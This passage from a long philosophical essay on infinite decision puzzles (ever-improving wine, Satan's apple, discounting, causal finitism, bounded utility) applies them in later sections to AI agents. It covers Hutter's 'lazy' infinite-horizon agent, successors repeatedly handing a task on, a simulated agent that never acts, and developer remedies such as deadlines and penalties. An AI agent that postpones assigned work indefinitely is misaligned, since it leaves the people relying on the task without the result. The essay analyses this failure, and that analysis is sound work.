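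- **No Worst:** it is never permissible to take an option that is worse than every other available one, unless it is the only option.
- **Independence:** if an option is permissible, it remains permissible when some of the other options are removed. Rubio takes this principle from the economist Amartya Sen.

If God could choose only between a given world and the worlds better than it, that world would be the worst option, so by No Worst God could not permissibly create it. By Independence, a world that is permissible on the full list stays permissible on any shorter list that includes it, so this world is not permissible on the full list either. The same is true of every world. In the classical theism that Rubio considers, God exists necessarily and is always rational and good, so a world that God cannot permissibly create is not possible. It follows that no world is possible, which is false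 because the actual world is possible.

Rubio concludes that a classical theist should exempt God from any norms about which world to create. God could then permissibly create even very bad worlds. Marilyn McCord Adams had already held, for other reasons, that God has no obligations to creatures. Rubio adds that God could still act for reasons, since not every reason requires one to act on it.

The argument about the shorter list also applies to the wine owner, who has no such exemption. If she could choose only year 100 or a later year, year 100 would be the worst option. By the same two principles, neither year 100 nor any other year is permissible on the merchant's form. When there are finitely many options, the principles rule out everything except the best, so a satisficer must reject at least one of the two principles.

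Rubio defends No Worst by arguing that the worst option has less to be said for it than any other. It has the least value in itself, and it is the only option that isn't better than some other option. He thinks someone who takes the worst option deserves criticism even if it is very good. But if the owner can choose only from year 100 onwards, the worst option is at most 0.01 worse than any other, which seems a small thing to criticise her for.

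Meacham's rule violates Independence. With a margin of 0.01, the owner may write "100" when every year is available. If the merchant then refuses to store the bottle beyond year 150, year 150 becomes the best option, worth about 0.993, and the rule requires her to choose it. Year 100 is now impermissible only because some better options were removed.

The owner could keep Independence by applying the margin even when there is a best option. Rubio rejects standards that depend on the available options because he thinks they conflict with Independence, but this one does not. Removing options cannot raise the least upper bound, so any remaining year that was within 0.01 of the old bound is within 0.01 of the new one. She would then violate only No Worst, and would never lose more than 0.01 by doing so.

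When the wine's value is unbounded, she has no margin to use. If she always counts any wine worth at least 100 as good enough, she respects Independence. But she may then drink in year 100 even if the merchant offers her only that year and year one million, a case where No Worst seems hard to deny. If she settles for 100 only when there is no best year, as Meacham's rule allows, she violates Independence.

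Someone who accepts both principles must say that rationality can require something nobody can do, and that the owner will be irrational whatever she writes on the form. This conflicts with the idea that people are only obliged to do what they can. Her choices need not all be equally bad, though, since year 100 is still much better than year two.

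## Removing the infinity: time limits, discounting and impossible cases

Binding, planning and satisficing are attempts to choose better in the wine and apple problems as they stand. Other replies change the problem. The owner might care less about wine she will drink later, she might lose the bottle, or the wine might have an expiry date. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody could ever face some of these cases.

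### Discounting and the risk of loss

Suppose the owner of the bounded wine values a glass 1 per cent less for each year she has to wait for it. A plan to drink in year n is then worth 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 1/n) to her at the start.

| Year of drinking | Value of the wine | Discount factor | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| 9 | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.904 | 0.814 |
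| 11 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.814 |
| 12 | 0.917 | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 0.362 |

Years 10 and 11 tie as the best years to drink, because the wine is 100/99 times as good in year 11 as in year 10, and 0.99 × 100/99 = 1. Before then the yearly improvement outweighs the discount, and afterwards it does not. A more patient owner waits longer. If she discounts by only 0.01 per cent a year, years 100 and 101 tie. As the year gets later, the discounted value falls towards 0, which is also the value of never drinking, so there is no longer a sudden drop at infinity.

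The same figures apply if she does not discount but has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the bottle. The chance that it survives n years is 0.99ⁿ, so a plan to drink in year n again has an expected value of 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 1/n). Real bottles do break, and the risk of loss gives even a perfectly patient owner a reason to drink. Discounting, by contrast, gives such an owner no advice, because it replaces her with one who minds waiting.

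Both remedies fail if the wine improves fast enough. They work for the unbounded wine, which improves by 1 each year. With a factor of 0.99, years 99 and 100 tie as the best. But if the wine's value grows by 2 per cent a year, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so it doubles about every 71 years and rises without limit. The owner again has a reason to wait every year, and gets nothing if she always does. The same problem arises for Landesman's charitable trust while it is still too small to meet the whole need. The share it could meet grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, so a donor who discounted by 1 per cent would keep putting off using it to feed the hungry.

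A risk of loss can also shrink too quickly to solve the puzzle. Suppose the owner gets better at looking after the bottle, so that her chance of losing it is 1 in 4 between years one and two, then 1 in 9 the next year, 1 in 16 the year after, and so on. The expected value of a plan to drink in year n is then 1/2 − 1/(2n²), which rises for ever towards 1/2, so the original puzzle remains with half as much at stake. In general, a plan to drink in year n + 1 beats a plan to drink in year n whenever the risk of losing the bottle in between is below 1/n².

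Discounting by the year does not help Eve, because she makes all her choices within two minutes. If she discounted by the piece instead, each piece would still be worth something, and in the no-influence case she would take every one.

### Deadlines, known and unknown

If the last year is known, backward induction solves the wine problem. If the apple has finitely many pieces, Eve cannot take infinitely many, so she eats them all and stays in Eden. If Satan cuts the apple into a thousand pieces and Eve must leave Eden if she takes more than a hundred, she eats the first hundred, which are the largest, and refuses the rest.

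The owner may instead know that the wine will turn to vinegar one day, but not when. A plan to drink in year n is then worth the wine's value in that year multiplied by the probability that it is still good. With the bounded wine, knowing that it will eventually turn is enough to guarantee that some year is best for drinking it. The probability that it is still good falls towards 0, however slowly, and the wine is never worth more than 1, so the value of waiting until year n also falls towards 0.

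If the wine improves without limit, the certainty that it will eventually spoil does not guarantee a best year to drink it. Suppose a wine that is still good in year n is worth n, and the probability that it is still good is 1/√n, or one in ten in year 100 and one in a hundred in year 10,000. This probability falls towards zero, so the wine is certain to spoil. But a plan to drink in year n has an expected value of n × 1/√n = √n, which is 10 for year 100 and 100 for year 10,000, so a later year is always better.

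Eve may be unsure how many pieces there are. If Satan has a 1 per cent chance of walking away after each piece, he will eventually leave with probability 1, and she can safely take whatever he offers. If instead there is one chance in a thousand that the pieces never run out, taking them all has an expected loss of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. She could avoid that loss by stopping after twenty pieces, and would give up very little apple. But in the no-influence case Satan's argument still applies to every piece, so making an infinite supply unlikely only reduces her expected loss.

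### Why bounding utility does not help

Some philosophers require a rational agent's utilities to have an upper bound. This requirement rules out neither case, because the bounded wine is never worth more than 1 and Eve's totals all lie between −10 and 1. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Trust in Bayes* (2008) with an agent whose utility cannot exceed $1. Someone offers her $0.50 today, then offers to exchange it for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the day after, and so on. If she accepts every exchange, she never collects anything.

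A bound on utility blocks McGee's Dutch book, the list of coin bets that together guarantee Bill Gates a loss of $1, because the stakes have to keep growing. On bet 9, Bill loses $766 if the first tails comes on toss 8 and gains $1,533 if it comes on toss 9. The loss is twice as likely as the gain, so he should accept only if the prize is worth more than 1,532 to him. If nothing he could win is worth more than 1,000, he will refuse bet 9 and all later bets. He can still take the first eight, which have a positive expected value.

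The bound works here because McGee's puzzle depends on chance. Whenever the first tails comes, at most two bets pay out, so Bill's winnings stop changing after finitely many bets. The puzzle arises only in the expected value, because ever larger prizes make up for their shrinking probabilities. Limiting the size of the prizes prevents this. The wine and apple problems have no probabilities to offset, and the outcome itself suddenly gets worse when the agent never stops.

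Arntzenius and colleagues do not think unbounded utility is the real source of trouble even in McGee's case. They divide each bet into smaller ones, each taken by a different person, who risks $1 to win more than $2. These bets are favourable even to people with bounded utilities, but the group is certain to lose $1 to Ivan. In a simpler example without chance, infinitely many friends, numbered from 0, stand in a line, and each friend n hands n dollars to friend n − 1, so everyone ends up $1 richer.

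They also think that unbounded preferences can be coherent. Their Methuselah says that for any probability, however small, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would rather have that chance of getting them than a guaranteed dollar. If he prefers a one-in-a-million chance of the years, they must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. Since he says this of every probability, his utilities must be unbounded.

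### Lin's wasted journey

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give a different argument against some unbounded preferences. Their character Lin values each extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible prize adds $1 to the ticket's expected value, so Lin values the ticket above any finite sum, although it is certain to pay a finite sum.

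A stranger offers Lin $100 and a ticket for a separate game of the same kind in exchange for her own ticket. The journey to make the trade costs $50, so she sets out. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than $116 to her, so she goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she would have been better off staying at home.

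Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, if someone would prefer one option to another given each possibility on a list, she should prefer it without knowing which possibility is true, even if the list is infinite. The finite version is central to standard decision theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for accepting it, such as that people who violate it may pay to avoid information, apply almost equally well to infinite lists.

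Bounded utilities are enough to satisfy the principle, but Russell and Isaacs show that they are not necessary. The principle does require a condition they call Limitedness, which rules out any endless series of prospects each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some baseline. Someone can value a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park and still meet this condition, as long as there is no endless series of still greater goods.

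The bounded wine is compatible with Limitedness. The unbounded wine is not, because the value of drinking it doubles from year 1 to year 2, from year 2 to year 4, and so on. So this argument counts against the preferences of the unbounded wine's owner because of how she would treat gambles, not because she might wait for ever. For Russell and Isaacs, Lin's mistake is to follow a plan that is worse than staying at home, when no other plan is sure to be better than that. They do not think it especially blameworthy to choose a dominated plan when every plan is dominated, as is the case with the wine.

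Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves a related conflict between unbounded utilities and a dominance principle for infinite mixtures of gambles. He thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way to resolve it. Russell and Isaacs are less sure. They find Methuselah's preferences reasonable, and they quote McGee's complaint that a bound on utility would require us to give up a thousand years of happiness that began late enough for a Snickers bar today.

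### Could anyone face these choices?

A more direct objection to Satan's apple is that nobody can complete infinitely many acts, as Eve must do in two minutes. The objection doesn't apply to Ever-Better Wine, because by any given year the owner has waited only finitely many times.

Aristotle's distinction between potential and actual infinity, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021), separates the two cases. A process is potentially infinite if it can always continue but is finite at every stage, such as repeatedly halving a line. An actual infinity would exist if such a process were complete. Aristotle rejected actual infinities but accepted that time is potentially infinite. He could therefore dismiss Eve's story as impossible, but he would still have to advise the wine owner. If she always waits, she has drunk nothing on every date, so it would not help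 her to reply that the bad result never arrives because "never" is not a date.

Alexander Pruss defends causal finitism, which holds that nothing can have infinitely many things in its causal history. In *Infinity, causation, and paradox*, he argues that many paradoxes share a structure, in which infinitely many items affect a single result, and that causal finitism resolves them all. In *Two ways of violating causal finitism* (2015), he says that a world can violate the doctrine only by containing an infinite regress of causes or an effect with infinitely many causes. Some apparently coherent physics violates it, since in an infinite Newtonian universe infinitely many bodies pull on each object at once.

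Eve's expulsion results from her taking infinitely many pieces, so it has infinitely many causes, and causal finitism rules out the apple case. Offering her only one piece a year would not avoid this problem. There would be no year by which she had taken infinitely many pieces, so God could punish her on a particular date only by foreseeing all her choices, and the punishment would again depend on infinitely many of them. Causal finitism also rules out Donald's empty pile of roubles at 1:00, which results from infinitely many burnings.

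Causal finitism does not rule out the wine case. There is a first year, so the owner's past contains no infinite regress. If she drinks in year 100, her earlier decisions to wait are among the causes, but there are only 99 of them. Even if she never drinks, no event at any date has infinitely many causes.

Causal finitism might still rule out an owner with genuine foreknowledge. Suppose her choice each year depends on foreseeing her choice the next year, which depends on foreseeing the one after, and so on. If her later choices cause what she foresees, her present choice has an infinite causal history. Pruss (2023) suggests that God's use of foreknowledge must similarly avoid endless chains of decisions that each depend on another. But an ordinary owner only predicts her choices from memory and knowledge of her own character, which causal finitism permits.

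To rule out the ordinary owner as well, a finitist would have to deny that the future can be endless. In *The End is Near*, Schmid examines whether familiar finitist arguments lead to this denial. These arguments rely on José Benardete's paradox about a series with no beginning, in which each member meets some condition exactly when no earlier member does. Yablo's Button is a puzzle of this form. Schmid constructs versions that run into the future and considers whether they are comparable to the original. The wine owner's problem also has this future-directed form, because she should drink exactly when she would not drink later. But her story contains no contradiction, since she can drink in some year. She lacks a self-consistent plan, and a finitist would need a further argument to conclude from this that time must end.

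### Which endless series are safe?

Instead of banning infinite series of decisions, one could try to identify those in which choosing the best act at every step does no harm. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, proposes that an agent should maximise expected utility at each step if the following conditions hold:

- At each step she chooses from finitely many sets of bets, fixed in advance, whose utilities are well defined.
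- The events that settle each set of bets are wholly independent of her other decisions and of the events that settle the others.
- The overall outcome is just the sum of the separate outcomes.

The apple case fails the last condition because the loss of Eden is not a sum of outcomes from the separate pieces. If Satan removed the penalty, the principle would apply, and Eve should eat every piece. The principle does not apply to the wine, because the owner can drink it next year only if she does not drink it now. It does not apply to McGee's bets either, because the same coin settles all of them.

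Pruss admits that his own paradox about unbounded utility is a counterexample to the principle. We can see how the principle fails from a series of gambles similar to one Pruss (2022) had discussed the month before. Suppose that on day n a gambler can pay 1 unit for a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of winning 2ⁿ⁺¹ units, and the draws are independent. Each gamble has an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1, so by the principle she should accept them all. But the chances of winning add up to only 1, so with probability 1 she will win only finitely many times. After her last win she pays every day for nothing, and eventually her losses exceed everything she has won.

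This happens after finitely many days, so the gambler need not complete an infinite series to be worse off. But bounding her utility would protect her. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units to her, she would refuse from day ten, when the chance of winning is 1 in 1,024.

Pruss suspects it matters whether a paradox violates his principle, but says he cannot quite identify why. He also worries that such a complicated principle may look ad hoc.

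### Is it legitimate to exclude the infinite cases?

Arntzenius and colleagues raise the same worry about bans on infinite cases in general. They consider excluding decisions with infinitely many options, requiring bounded utilities and ignoring agents who divide their beliefs among infinitely many possibilities. They regard these bans as a last resort, because the bans seem ad hoc and would not explain what the puzzles have in common. The wine puzzle supports their objection, since it still arises if utility is bounded or if causal finitism is true.

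The economist John Quiggin (2004) criticised their paper from the opposite side in *Paradoxes and infinity*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He argues that people are finite creatures in a finite universe, who use infinite sets only because they are more convenient than very large finite ones. He concludes that if a result holds for every finite number but is strictly reversed in the infinite case, someone has posed the problem incorrectly. He therefore thinks it "profoundly mistaken", except in dealings with supernatural beings, to draw practical lessons from the difference between making infinitely many decisions at once and making them in order.

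Both main puzzles contain such a reversal, since continuing as long as possible is best with finitely many steps but ends badly with infinitely many. Quiggin's test therefore picks out the right cases, and he has good reason to say that nobody should run a real wine cellar assuming it will last forever.

Matt Weiner remarked in the comments on Quiggin's post that if people never face infinitely many decisions, a claim about such decisions doesn't apply to them but isn't thereby mistaken. The conclusions of Arntzenius and colleagues could therefore still be true. Another commenter replied that some of the paradoxes need only a quantity that can take any finite size, and that unbounded time is enough to produce them. The wine is a clear example. To exclude it, Quiggin needs a last possible date for drinking, and a finite number of particles does not obviously guarantee one.

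A third commenter, Bill Carone, recommended treating every infinity as the limit of finite cases and taking the limit only at the end of the calculation. For the wine, this means solving the problem with a deadline and then moving the deadline later and later. The value of the best plan approaches 1, but the recommended year gets later without limit, so the method gives a limit on how well she can do but no year in which to drink. Carone accepts that mathematics will sometimes give no answer. Yudkowsky is also suspicious of infinities that nobody has constructed as limits, but he allows that he might live in an unbounded universe. In that case, he argues, a rational agent's choice in an infinite problem need not be the limit of her choices in the finite ones, because the finite payoffs do not approach the infinite payoff either.

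## AI agents that expect better successors

An AI agent might run with no fixed end date, or pass its tasks to an endless series of successors. Researchers who define ideal agents therefore ran into the wine problem when they had to decide how far ahead such an agent should look.

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI starts with a probability for every environment a computer could simulate, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It updates these probabilities as it learns and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could do this calculation exactly, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the reward an agent can expect across all these environments, weighted towards simpler ones.

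### Immortal agents are lazy

AIXI acts in cycles, each consisting of an action followed by an observation and a reward. It sums rewards up to a horizon, the last cycle it takes into account. Hutter regards the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in the model. He considers removing this arbitrariness by letting the horizon go to infinity. In each cycle, the agent would then take an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

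He shows what can go wrong with an example headed "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row may then take l days of holiday. A day's holiday is worth 1 and a day's work is worth 0. Ten days of work therefore allow 100 days off, and 100 days allow 10,000. An agent that will exist for 110 days does best by working for the first ten and resting for the other 100. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would be on holiday only about two-thirds of the time.

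An agent with 10,100 days should work for the first 100, and one with a longer life should start its holiday later still. So on any given day, an agent with a long enough lifetime does best to work. The agent with an infinite horizon therefore works every day, never takes its holiday, and gets nothing. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably fail in the same way once it had learned the rules.

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives a simpler example that matches the bounded wine exactly. An agent gets a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action in cycle k. With an infinite horizon, the agent never takes that action.

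### Horizons that move with the agent

A finite horizon solves this problem only if its end point is fixed. Hutter considers an agent that always looks at the present cycle and the next one. In cycle ten it plans to act in cycle eleven. But in cycle eleven it also considers cycle twelve, when the reward would be higher still, so it postpones acting. It does the same in every later cycle and so never acts. Looking further ahead would not help, because an agent that always looked 100 cycles ahead would always plan to act in the last of them.

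This agent differs from a wine owner who never asks when she will drink. It has a definite plan to act, but it judges plans by a different standard each time it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove exactly which standards avoid this. Let dₜᵏ be the weight that an agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

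dₜᵏ = αₖ × dₜ¹ for every t from k onwards.

As an agent ages, its weights may all change by the same factor, but their proportions must stay the same. The two-cycle agent breaks this rule. In cycle ten it gives cycle twelve no weight, but in cycle eleven it weights cycles eleven and twelve equally.

The table applies four ways of weighting rewards to Hutter's example.

| Weights | Does the agent keep its plans? | When it acts |
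|---|---|---|
| Equal up to cycle 100, then zero | Yes | Cycle 100 |
| Equal for the present cycle and the next 99 | No | Never |
| Reduced by 1 per cent a cycle | Yes | Cycle 10 or 11 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) for cycle t | Yes | Cycle 2 |

With the weights in the last row, the agent looks further ahead as it ages. In cycle ten, half the remaining weight falls on the next ten cycles, and in cycle 100, half falls on the next hundred. Yet it acts almost at once, because the relative weights it gives any two future cycles never change. So a lengthening horizon need not lead to endless delay. If the agent fixes its weights at the start and they fall towards zero, there is a best cycle in which to take a bounded reward, as with the discounted wine.

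Each of these remedies has a drawback. An agent can use a fixed lifetime only if it knows its lifetime, and Hutter points out that people often decide how long to run a system by looking at how well it performs. Discounting makes an agent neglect distant rewards, and for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

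The choice of horizon matters a great deal in the wine problem, although Hutter was unsure whether it matters much, provided that the horizon is very large and simple to describe, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles. An agent with that horizon would wait for the last cycle, whose number has almost 20,000 digits, so nobody would ever see the result.

### Handing a task to a better successor

An agent with a shorter life can still put off a task by leaving it to a successor, a later and usually more capable agent. It can realistically expect a better successor because developers replace their models quickly. For example, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested eight language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Both came out in 2024, and their developers had released several newer models by the time the study appeared.

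Suppose successive generations of AI agents share one task, such as designing a vaccine. If generation n does it, the result is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Each generation can do the task or hand it to the next, and each handover has a 10 per cent chance of losing the task for good, perhaps because the project closes or the files disappear. Every generation aims to maximise the expected value of the result.

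A plan to hand the task on h times is worth 0.9ʰ × (1 − 1/2ʰ⁺¹). This is 0.5 with no handovers, 0.675 with one, 0.709 with two and 0.683 with three. The best plan is therefore to hand the task on twice and have the third generation do it.

The generations can carry out this plan without binding one another. Handing the task on is worth at most 0.9, because the task has a 90% chance of surviving the next handover and no result is worth more than 1. The fourth generation can get 0.938 by doing the task itself, so it should do so whatever its successors would do. The same is true of every later generation, so the earlier generations can reason backwards from the fourth.

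| Generation | Value of doing the task | Value of handing it on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.872 | Do it |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.844 | Do it |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.788 | Hand it on |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.709 | Hand it on |

Deferral is therefore not always a mistake. The first generation is right to leave the task to later generations, since it can predict that the third will do it. Each generation determines whether the next has anything to decide, whereas Eve's advisors cannot influence one another.

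A smaller risk of losing the task at each handover justifies a longer but still limited delay. If the risk is 1 per cent, the sixth generation should act, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the ninth should. If the risk is above one in three, the first generation should do the task itself.

If handovers carry no risk, the model becomes the wine problem. A plan with h handovers is worth 1 − 1/2ʰ⁺¹, so adding one more is always better. But if every generation hands the task on, the result is worth 0. No plan is self-consistent, for the same reason as with the wine. An agent that used Pollock's locally global planning could keep improving its plan by adding handovers.

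As with the bottle, a risk of loss does not end the delay if it shrinks fast enough. If the chance of loss is below 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), generation n gains by handing the task to a successor that will do it. This threshold is 1/15 for the third generation and 1/2,047 for the tenth. Better agents may be better at handovers, but companies fail and priorities change however capable the agents are, so real projects surely face some risk that does not shrink toward zero. That risk will eventually give a generation reason to act.

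Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox also concerns agents that leave a task to their successors, but for a different reason. Some agent must press a button once, and pressing it later is no better than pressing it now. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later one will. Suppose each agent also assumes that whatever its successor proves is true. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or prove that a later agent will, so it leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button, and each agent has "proved" the false claim that a later one will. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so agents that assume this about successors using the same system can go wrong. The paradox arises because the agents trust their successors'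 proofs, whereas in the handover model without risk the difficulty comes from the values themselves, and even agents with no false beliefs would have no best generation to choose.

### Waiting for better tools

People have long faced practical versions of the same choice. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which civilisations keep postponing a voyage to the stars because any ship they launch might be overtaken by a faster one built later. He shows that there is still a best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at about 1.4 per cent a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years, and their journey will take 145 years.

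A simplified calculation shows why there is a best date to leave. Suppose the journey would take 1,000 years today and becomes 1 per cent shorter with each year of waiting. At first, waiting a year saves ten years of travel. After about 230 years the journey takes only 100 years, so waiting another year saves just one year of travel and the travellers arrive no sooner. If they leave then, they reach the star about 330 years from now, the earliest possible arrival. They can stop waiting because they care when they arrive, whereas the wine owner loses nothing by waiting another year.

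Kennedy warns travellers against waiting for a breakthrough that would beat the known rate of growth. He argues in his paper's closing paragraph, reproduced on the blog Centauri Dreams, that a discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) considers whether to wait when light sails might reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), Heller's models give a speed above which there is no advantage in waiting. Since nothing travels faster than light and the star is more than four light years away, waiting could never shorten a 20-year journey by as much as 16 years.

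AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model, because chips improve while they wait. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* (2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget that must finish by a date T. If it buys its chips and starts at time S, the computation it gets per dollar is

F = (T − S) × H(S),

where H(S) is the performance per dollar of the chips on sale at S. If H grows at a rate g, a short wait raises the second factor by a proportion g per year and lowers the first by a proportion 1/(T − S) per year. These effects balance when T − S = 1/g. Epoch AI estimated g at 0.281 from improvements in hardware alone, which gives a run of about 3.55 years. A developer with a deadline at the start of 2030 should therefore have started around the middle of 2026.

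Faster progress gives developers a reason to start later and train for less time. After allowing for other trends, including better software, *The Longest Training Run* estimates that the best length for a run is less than 1.2 years if the developer can upgrade its chips during the run, and less than three months if it can't. A later forum post, *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, disputed this conclusion. In practice, developers have been training for longer. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening.

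This calculation gives a start date only because the deadline is fixed. Without a deadline, a developer that wanted as much computation as possible from a three-year run would always do better to start later. If a developer with the 3.55-year figure instead always aims to finish five years from the present date, the formula will always give a further wait of 1.45 years, and the developer will never start. It is then in the same position as Hutter's agent with a moving horizon.

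### Have AI systems deferred without end?

No published study appears to show a deployed AI system putting off a task for ever in the hope of a better successor, but something like endless deferral has occurred in simulation. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a small simulated agent that could stay where it was for an immediate reward or move away to collect a delayed one. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the kind that led the student in the background section to put off her essay, the agent planned at every step to stay once more and then leave, so it never left. The agent acted consistently with the other hyperbolic settings the researchers measured, which surprised them.

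That agent resembles the student more than the wine owner, because its preferences changed over time. Many game-playing programs use fixed-depth search, which looks a set number of moves ahead and so has the same moving horizon that makes Hutter's agent fail. But Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in these programs, probably because few games reward endless postponement.

Bogdanov and colleagues tested language models on a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, a model could claim 1 point and finish, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received 2 points, so waiting was the right choice. The models claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, about one in six. When they claimed in the last six steps, they most often justified it by weighing costs and benefits, although they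 had only a few steps left to wait for double the reward.

Their results show impatience in some runs, but the runs in which a model waited are not evidence that it would defer forever, because the task had a last step and the models that waited for it followed the strategy that backward induction gives. Bogdanov and colleagues also caution that their controlled setting is not a substitute for real deployment. A test closer to the Ever-Better Wine problem would raise the reward at every step, give nothing to a model that never claimed it, and not reveal when the run would end. Even this test could show only that a model waited unreasonably long, since every experiment ends.

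### Remedies for agents with successors

Suppose that handovers carry no risk, so the agents have no natural reason to stop handing the task on. Their developers could set a deadline, such as closing the project after the tenth generation. The tenth generation should then do the task, for a result worth 0.999, and all the earlier ones should hand it on. The deadline must be a particular generation or date, and the agents should not be able to move it. It has no effect if the developers extend the project whenever a better model is about to appear. Even a fixed deadline may allow a long delay for little benefit, because the fifth generation could already have achieved 0.969.

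A penalty for delay deals with this better. If each handover subtracts 0.05, the fourth generation should do the task, because its successor would improve the result by only 0.031. As in the model with a risk of loss, each generation can work this out for itself. The size of the penalty matters, however, because at 0.3 per handover the first generation would do the task at once, for 0.5. If delay does real harm, as it would if people were falling ill while waiting for the vaccine, developers can avoid choosing an arbitrary figure. They need only make sure that the agents count this harm.

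They could also give the agents a fixed standard, such as an instruction to do the task as soon as the result would be worth at least 0.9. The fourth generation would then have to act. An instruction to produce the best result that any model could achieve would fail, as a rising standard does for the wine. The wine's owner knows it will keep improving, but progress in AI could stall. If it stalled at 0.85, no generation would meet a standard of 0.9, and the task would never get done. A deadline by which some generation must act regardless would prevent this.

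Finally, the first generation could leave its successors a commitment, for example that every generation from the third onward must do the task if it is still undone. A person who makes a plan only has to persuade her later self to follow it, but an AI agent has to rely on its developers to pass the commitment on, and they may train the next model from scratch with different instructions.

Like the wine owner's, this commitment need not be perfectly reliable. If each generation from the third onwards has an independent one-in-ten chance of ignoring it and handing the task on, the expected result is about 0.882. This is slightly better than the third generation's 0.875, because any delay leaves the task to a more capable agent. But failures in successive models may not be independent. If a model that ignores the commitment also fails to pass it on, and its successors then defer for ever, the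 expected result falls to 0.9 × 0.875, or about 0.788. Developers could reduce this danger by storing the commitment outside the models, so that each new generation receives it whatever its predecessor did.
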